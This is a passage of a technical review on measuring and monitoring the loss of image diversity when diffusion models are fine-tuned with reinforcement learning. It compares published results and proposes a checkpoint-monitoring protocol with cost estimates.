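The main comparison also leaves out settings in which any seed missed the threshold, even though a developer would want to know what happened to them. The paper's full tables include these settings, with the failed seeds measured at their peak. These settings have lower average rewards, so their diversity scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

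#### Chance at the threshold

Reporting the first checkpoint that reaches a threshold tends to overstate the model's score, much as reporting the best of many checkpoints does. Suppose the threshold is a GenEval score of 0.95 and a model has levelled off at a true score of 0.945. With 2,212 independent pass-or-fail prompts, it has about a 15% chance of reaching the threshold at any one check, and about an 80% chance of reaching it at least once in ten independent checks. Repeated checks on the same prompts are not independent, so the real chance over ten checks would be lower, but a model whose true score is slightly below the threshold can still pass.

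Passaro and colleagues choose checkpoints on the test prompts, so the reported GenEval scores are likely to be slightly too high. This should affect the diversity results less, because the choice doesn't depend on diversity. It doesn't depend on the DrawBench prompts either, so the DrawBench results are a useful check.

#### Gaps between checkpoints

A model's score can also jump past the threshold between checkpoints. RSM's score went from 0.94 at one checkpoint to 0.97 at the next, so the researchers used the 0.94 checkpoint. The GenEval-only DiffusionNFT model scored 0.96 at its first checkpoint past 0.95. The models are therefore matched less closely than the column heading "0.95" suggests.

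The mismatch probably doesn't explain RSM's poor result. RSM had slightly less diversity than Flow-GRPO despite a slightly lower reward, and more training would be unlikely to restore it. DiffusionNFT's extra 0.01 could have reduced its diversity. The size of that reduction depends on how quickly diversity was changing at that point, which can't be measured from a single checkpoint.

Checking RAM every 10 steps makes this problem much smaller. Between 0.95 and 0.96, the run with β = 2 gained an average of about 0.0015 every 10 steps, less than the error in a single measurement. Saving checkpoints more often would not have noticeably improved the match.

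### When nearly equal rewards are not equal

Yan and colleagues compare seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, after training each until its Aesthetic Score was close to 6.0. The table below orders them by the score they reached. LPIPS measures perceptual distance between images, and a higher value means more variety.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Gain over base model | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS diversity |
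|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.514 | – | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.445 | 0.793 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.453 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 0.456 | 0.829 | 72.4 | 0.640 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.490 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 0.497 | 0.723 | 74.3 | 0.548 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 0.515 | 0.965 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.558 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |

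TDPO's gain over the base model's score of 5.514 is 23% larger than SGPO's, although their final scores look almost identical, so the two models were not optimized to the same extent. SGPO, the paper's own method, stopped at a lower reward than five of the six methods it was compared with, which gives it a small advantage on every other metric.

That advantage is too small to explain most of SGPO's lead. DPOK and D3PO reached nearly the same Aesthetic Score as SGPO, and both did worse on all three other measures. DDPO is the most informative comparison because SGPO is an addition to it. DDPO's reward gain was only 8% larger than SGPO's, but its FID was almost twice as high. The lead over B2Diff is less certain, because B2Diff gained 14% more reward and still came close to SGPO on every measure. The difference might disappear if the two were compared at equal reward. The table doesn't report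 variation between seeds, which would help settle this.

Zhang and colleagues similarly take their sample images from models with Aesthetic Scores within 0.1 of 7, and they generate all the images with the same random seed. This is a fair way to compare methods from one starting point, but it can't show whether different seeds still lead to different pictures.

For their main evidence, they plot a held-out preference score against the target reward for the whole of training, so they don't have to choose a single reward level. The plots show that when they increased DDPO's updates from two to 100 per epoch, it needed fewer generated images to reach a given reward but did worse on the held-out scores, which learning curves alone would not have shown.

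The two papers report opposite results for TDPO, even though both compare methods at similar target rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on Aesthetic Score with TDPO did better on ImageReward than one trained with DDPO. In Yan and colleagues' table, DDPO scores higher, at 0.897 against 0.676 for TDPO. Zhang and colleagues ran TDPO, their own method, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 45 animal names as prompts, whereas Yan and colleagues ran it as a baseline on v1.5. Differences in the base model, prompts or training settings could explain the reversal, since matching the reward doesn't control for any of them.

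## Measuring diversity throughout a long run

Matched-reward comparisons measure each model once, so they can't show when its images lost diversity or whether diversity was still falling. Passaro and colleagues also measured diversity every 30 steps for one setting, SD3.5-M trained on GenEval using RAM with β = 1, and averaged the results over three training seeds.

In the first 30 steps, DreamSim diversity on GenEval prompts fell from 0.302 to 0.179, while ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12. From step 60 on, diversity stayed between 0.155 and 0.168. More than four-fifths of the loss therefore happened in the first 30 steps, long before any of the three seeds reached a GenEval score of 0.95.

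Someone who first measured at step 60 would have seen an almost flat curve and might have concluded that training did not affect diversity. Other runs lose diversity slowly over hundreds of steps. To catch both patterns, researchers need to measure the base model, measure often at the start, and keep measuring after the reward levels off.

### What each measure can miss

DreamSim diversity is the average distance between pairs of images made for the same prompt:

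diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − z_i · z_j)

Here z_i is the DreamSim feature vector of image i, scaled to length 1. Because the measure is an average, a broad spread and a few tight clusters can have the same value. If a model generates only two pictures for a prompt, 32 copies of each, and the two are 0.6 apart, its diversity is 0.305, slightly above the base model's 0.302.

The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of distinct images from the same similarities. It would be about 1.8 for the model with two pictures and 6.4 for 64 images that are all 0.305 apart.

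Neither measure reliably captures rare kinds of image. If 2% of a model's images for a prompt show an unusual composition, a sample of 64 images has a 27% chance of containing none of them. Distorted images can also raise both scores, since they may look very different from the others.

LPIPS, which Yan and colleagues used in their comparison of seven methods, compares two images position by position:

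LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/(H_l·W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (f_l(x)_{hw} − f_l(x′)_{hw})‖²

The sum runs over several layers l of an image-recognition network and over every position (h, w) in a layer of height H_l and width W_l. The vector f_l holds the normalized features at that position, and the weights w_l are fitted to human judgements of similarity. Averaging LPIPS over pairs of images gives a diversity score. LPIPS compares matching positions, so moving an object across the picture produces a large distance. A model that always drew the same dog, but in different places, could therefore keep a high diversity score.

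For drift, the Fréchet distance between the fine-tuned and base models' images is

drift = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² + tr(Σ + Σ_ref − 2(Σ_ref^{1/2} Σ Σ_ref^{1/2})^{1/2})

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the fine-tuned model's image features, and μ_ref and Σ_ref are those of the base model. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the base model's standard deviation is 1, a model that shifts its mean by 1 and keeps all its variety has a drift of 1. So does a model that collapses onto the old mean and loses all its variety. Drift also can't tell an improvement from damage.

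Researchers should calculate drift separately for each prompt and then average the results, as Passaro and colleagues do. Pooling the images from all prompts can hide homogenization, because different prompts still produce different pictures. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 within each prompt and 9 between prompts. If the variance within prompts falls to zero, the average drift per prompt is 1, but the drift of the pooled images is 0.026.

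### Same scores, half the distance

A small example shows why preference scores can't replace these measures. A model draws four images of a dog, each from a different seed. At step 100, their preference scores are 21.7, 21.9, 22.1 and 22.3. At step 1,000, the same seeds produce images with the same scores, but the dogs now share a breed, pose and background. The table shows the distances between the images.

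| Pair of seeds | Distance at step 100 | Distance at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The mean preference score is 22.0 at both checkpoints, although diversity has halved. GRPO's advantages would also be identical, so training would not push the model to recover the lost diversity.

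### What DiverseGRPO and DRIFT measured

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for variety. It sorts the images for each prompt into clusters by DreamSim distance and gives a larger bonus to images in small clusters. It also limits training changes more strongly in the first few sampling steps than in later ones. In a test where images shared some of their sampling steps, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

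The DiverseGRPO paper plots quality and diversity throughout training. The method's quality scores were similar to Flow-GRPO's, but its diversity declined more slowly. Because diversity still declined, the curves are better evidence that the method delays the loss of diversity than that it prevents it. The paper's table gives the following results for single checkpoints.

| Base model | Target reward | DreamSim diversity, Flow-GRPO without KL | DreamSim diversity, DiverseGRPO |
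|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| SD3.5-M | HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 |

The table has no row for the base models, so readers can't tell how much diversity either method lost. The researchers also left the KL penalty out of Flow-GRPO, saying it slows quality improvement too much for a direct comparison. The comparison therefore uses the setting in which Flow-GRPO is known to collapse.

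*Beyond the Dirac Delta* includes both missing comparisons, the base model and a run with a KL penalty, in its results for SD3.5-M trained on PickScore. Liu and colleagues introduce DRIFT (unrelated to drift as a measure), a method that rewards each image for differing from the others in its group. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range of images a fine-tuned model still covers. The researchers rescaled the reward to run from 0 to 1.

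| Model | DreamSim diversity | Vendi Score | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

DRIFT had the highest reward of these models and the most diversity of the fine-tuned ones. How much of the base model's diversity it kept depends heavily on the measure: 73% by DreamSim diversity, 61% by Vendi Score, but only 17% by recall. Recall can also fall when a model shifts to new kinds of image, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that DRIFT produces only a few kinds.

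The ranking can also depend on the diversity measure. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained with HPSv2, DRIFT had higher DreamSim diversity than DiverseGRPO (0.574 against 0.489) but a lower Vendi Score (45.9 against 48.7). DRIFT's training reward uses DreamSim, so the Vendi Score and recall are useful checks.

The DRIFT paper also measured diversity during training. It reports that the region covered by GRPO's images shrank steadily, and it plots diversity curves for different DRIFT settings. But its main table gives only one value per method, which can't show whether DRIFT's diversity had stopped falling.

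DRIFT's diversity bonus changes which model is best, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it doesn't. By their own calculation, the bonus for a whole sampling run is proportional to the diversity of the finished image, so an image with a slightly lower reward can score higher overall if it differs enough from the rest of its group. The bonus could therefore do more than delay the loss of variety, but longer runs are needed to show whether DRIFT settles at an acceptable level of diversity.

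DreamSim values from different papers are not comparable. Passaro and colleagues give SD3.5-M a diversity of 0.302 on GenEval prompts, less than half of the 0.647 in the DRIFT paper. The DRIFT reward uses squared distances, which are twice as large as the distances in the formula above. If the 0.647 figure uses them too, it is equivalent to 0.324, which is much closer to 0.302. Passaro and colleagues also get a different value, 0.405, for the same model and prompts when they use DreamSim's other encoder.

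### Why one set of prompts is not enough

In Passaro and colleagues' OCR runs with β = 2, RAM lost 50% of its DreamSim diversity on the task's own prompts (from 0.258 to 0.128) but only 11% on DrawBench (from 0.274 to 0.245). Researchers who measured diversity only on DrawBench would have missed most of the loss.

The encoder also affects the size of this contrast. The figures above use the OpenCLIP version of DreamSim. With the DINO version, the loss of diversity was 19% on OCR prompts and 7% on DrawBench. The encoders may differ because CLIP-type networks respond strongly to written words, so pictures dominated by the same lettering get similar embeddings even if the scenes behind it differ.

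GenEval training affected general prompts more. At the same β, diversity fell by 44% on GenEval prompts and by 24% on DrawBench. A developer can't assume that diversity will fall only on the training task's prompts, or that a general set of prompts will reveal the loss.

### A study that followed 1,000 epochs

The longest repeated measurement of diversity here comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to draw microscope images of microtubules, thin filaments found in cells. A mask tells the model where each filament should go. The model was trained on real images with no reward to maximize, so the study provides no evidence about GRPO or the KL penalty, but it does show what a long series of measurements can reveal.

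The researchers measured 200 checkpoints over 1,000 epochs, using 200 generated images for each. Similarity to real images levelled off by about epoch 100. Diversity was highest near epoch 250 and later collapsed, as the model's images narrowed to a small range of colours and textures.

A Fréchet score comparing the generated images with real ones did not detect the loss of diversity. One appendix describes this score as "flat and noisy" late in training, while another describes it as improving. The last checkpoint scored 0.07 and the researchers' chosen checkpoint, from epoch 315, scored 0.14 (lower is better), even though the last checkpoint's images were more alike.

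The loss of diversity made the images less useful as training data. The researchers used images from each checkpoint to train a second network to find filaments in real recordings. With images from epoch 315, the network's median overlap score was 0.67, about the same as with real training images (0.66). With images from the last checkpoint, it was 0.52, and it was lower in all four test splits.

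The best stopping point was less certain than the collapse. Epoch 350 ranked first after Koddenbrock and colleagues corrected their selection by using reference images that the model had not trained on. It also ranked first with three other encoders, but with CLIP the best was epoch 485. The choice of diversity measure mattered less, since their average-similarity measure and the Vendi Score had an absolute correlation of 0.98 across 161 checkpoints.

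The cause may not apply to text-to-image models. Here, the mask fixes most of the layout, so mainly colour and texture can collapse, and the training set had only 2,961 small images.

### A monitoring protocol

Researchers should use the same prompts and noise seeds at every checkpoint, and keep them out of training. Yan, Zhai and colleagues point out in *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) that a different seed can change an image's composition, quality and match to the prompt. With fixed seeds and a deterministic sampler, any difference between checkpoints comes from training. Researchers should also keep the number of images, image size, sampling steps and guidance scale fixed.

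The prompts should come from both the training task and a general set such as DrawBench. Researchers should measure both diversity and drift, with drift measured from the original base model even if training uses a moving reference. If diversity is steady but drift keeps growing, the model is still changing, perhaps towards the oversaturated colours that Hong and colleagues saw.

#### Beyond the average

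Mean diversity can hide a complete collapse on a few prompts. If it falls by 10%, every prompt may have lost a tenth of its diversity, or one prompt in ten may have lost all of it. A report should show the distribution across prompts, for example the diversity of the lowest tenth of prompts and the share of prompts that have lost more than half of their diversity.

Several training seeds are necessary because the same recipe can produce different amounts of damage, as RAM did at β = 1. A plot should show each seed's curve separately, because averaging three runs can make one run's collapse look like a mild decline in all of them.

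#### When to stop

Researchers should write down the stopping rule before training. For example, they could stop when mean diversity on either set of prompts falls below 80% of the base model's level at two measurements in a row. The right percentage depends on what the developer needs, but choosing it beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.

An 80% rule would be hard to meet with current methods. The RAM run at the start of this section had already dropped to 59% of its original diversity after 30 steps. In Passaro and colleagues' main GenEval comparison, the most diverse model at a score of 0.95 kept 72%. A developer who applied the rule would learn early that the recipe couldn't reach the target score without losing too much diversity.

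Training should then continue past the chosen checkpoint, for example until the run is twice as long. The developer can still release the earlier model, but the extra training shows whether it came from a stable stretch of the run or from just before a collapse. Researchers should also keep all the checkpoints for later audits.

### What monitoring costs

Passaro and colleagues' protocol generates 64 images for each of 256 prompts, or 16,384 images per checkpoint. Measuring diversity on both task prompts and general prompts doubles this to 32,768. Their training generates 1,152 images per step, so one full measurement takes about as many images as 28 training steps.

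A smaller panel could use 64 prompts from each set with eight images per prompt, or 1,024 images in total, which is fewer than one training step generates. The table compares three plans for a run of 1,500 steps, each of which includes a measurement of the base model at the start.

| Plan | Images generated for monitoring | Compared with images generated for training |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel every 30 steps | 1,671,168 | 97% |
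| Small panel every 30 steps | 52,224 | 3% |
| Small panel every 30 steps, plus six full panels | 248,832 | 14% |

The share of computing time should be lower than these percentages, because training also updates the model after generating each batch. A few extra small panels in the first 30 steps would add very little computing time and could catch an early collapse in diversity.

The small panel's eight images are too few to estimate how the features vary together, so drift should be measured on the full panels. A composition that appears in 2% of images would also be missing from 85% of samples of eight. The small panel only needs to follow average diversity closely enough to show when a full measurement is needed.

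### Finding a slow decline

A decline in diversity can be too slow to see between neighbouring checkpoints but obvious over a longer stretch. Suppose mean diversity starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.001 between measurements, and the small panel has 64 task prompts. Some prompts allow more variety than others, so assume measured diversity has a standard deviation of 0.08 across prompts. Assume also that, with fixed prompts and seeds, the change in diversity has a standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts.

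The standard error of the average change is 0.02/√64 = 0.0025 if researchers use the same prompts each time, but 0.08·√(2/64) ≈ 0.014 if they draw new ones, because the differences between prompts then no longer cancel out.

| Measurements compared | True change | Size of change, same prompts | Size of change, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring | −0.001 | 0.4 standard errors | 0.07 standard errors |
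| 20 intervals apart | −0.020 | 8 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |

A one-sided test at the usual 5% level would detect the change between neighbouring checkpoints only about 11% of the time, even with the same prompts. Researchers who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could repeatedly conclude that nothing had changed. After 20 intervals, or 600 steps at the spacing above, the decline would be clear with the same prompts but still uncertain with new ones.

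The assumed variation between prompts may be too small over long stretches, because some prompts could collapse while others hardly change. Even if the standard deviation of the changes were twice as large, the decline over 20 intervals would still be four standard errors. However, this comparison covers only one training run, and adding prompts wouldn't show how much the result varies between training seeds.

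### Objections to routine monitoring

It is reasonable to object that full panels take too many resources, but this objection is weaker for small panels. A team without the resources to measure diversity during training can save the checkpoints and measure them later. It would be too late to stop the run early, but the team could still find out when the decline began.

A more serious problem is that training can target the diversity measure itself. In Passaro and colleagues' OCR experiments, one method added a reward based on the DINO version of DreamSim. Its images for OCR prompts were 16% more diverse than the base model's by that version but 13% less diverse by the OpenCLIP version, which it had not trained on, so reporting only the DINO figure would have presented a loss as a gain.

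Models can also raise a diversity score by drawing strange or broken images, so DRIFT caps its diversity bonus. Researchers can protect the measurement by keeping at least one encoder out of training and checkpoint selection, and by looking at grids of images from the same prompt. If diversity rises while held-out quality scores fall, the extra variety may consist of defects.

Some loss of diversity is also legitimate. Part of the earlier variety came from mistakes that the model now makes less often, and some prompts, such as one for a particular word on a plain white sign, have few correct images. Liu and colleagues say that DRIFT is mainly for tasks with several valid outputs.

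By measuring diversity among correct images only, researchers can check whether training removed variety that the prompt allowed. Suppose the base model's 64 images for a prompt have a diversity of 0.30, but only 24 are correct, and those have a diversity of 0.24. After training, nearly all the images are correct and their diversity is 0.16. Overall diversity has fallen by 0.14, but diversity among correct images has fallen by 0.08, so the model has lost some of the allowed variety. If the prompt permits only one kind of picture, the base model's correct images will already be alike, and the comparison will show little loss.

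This check needs enough correct images from the base model, so it works poorly for the hardest prompts, where the base model almost never succeeds. It also depends on an automatic checker that can make mistakes. Many task prompts still leave plenty of room for variety. For example, a request for a bench to the left of a bear doesn't specify the weather, the camera angle or the kind of bear.
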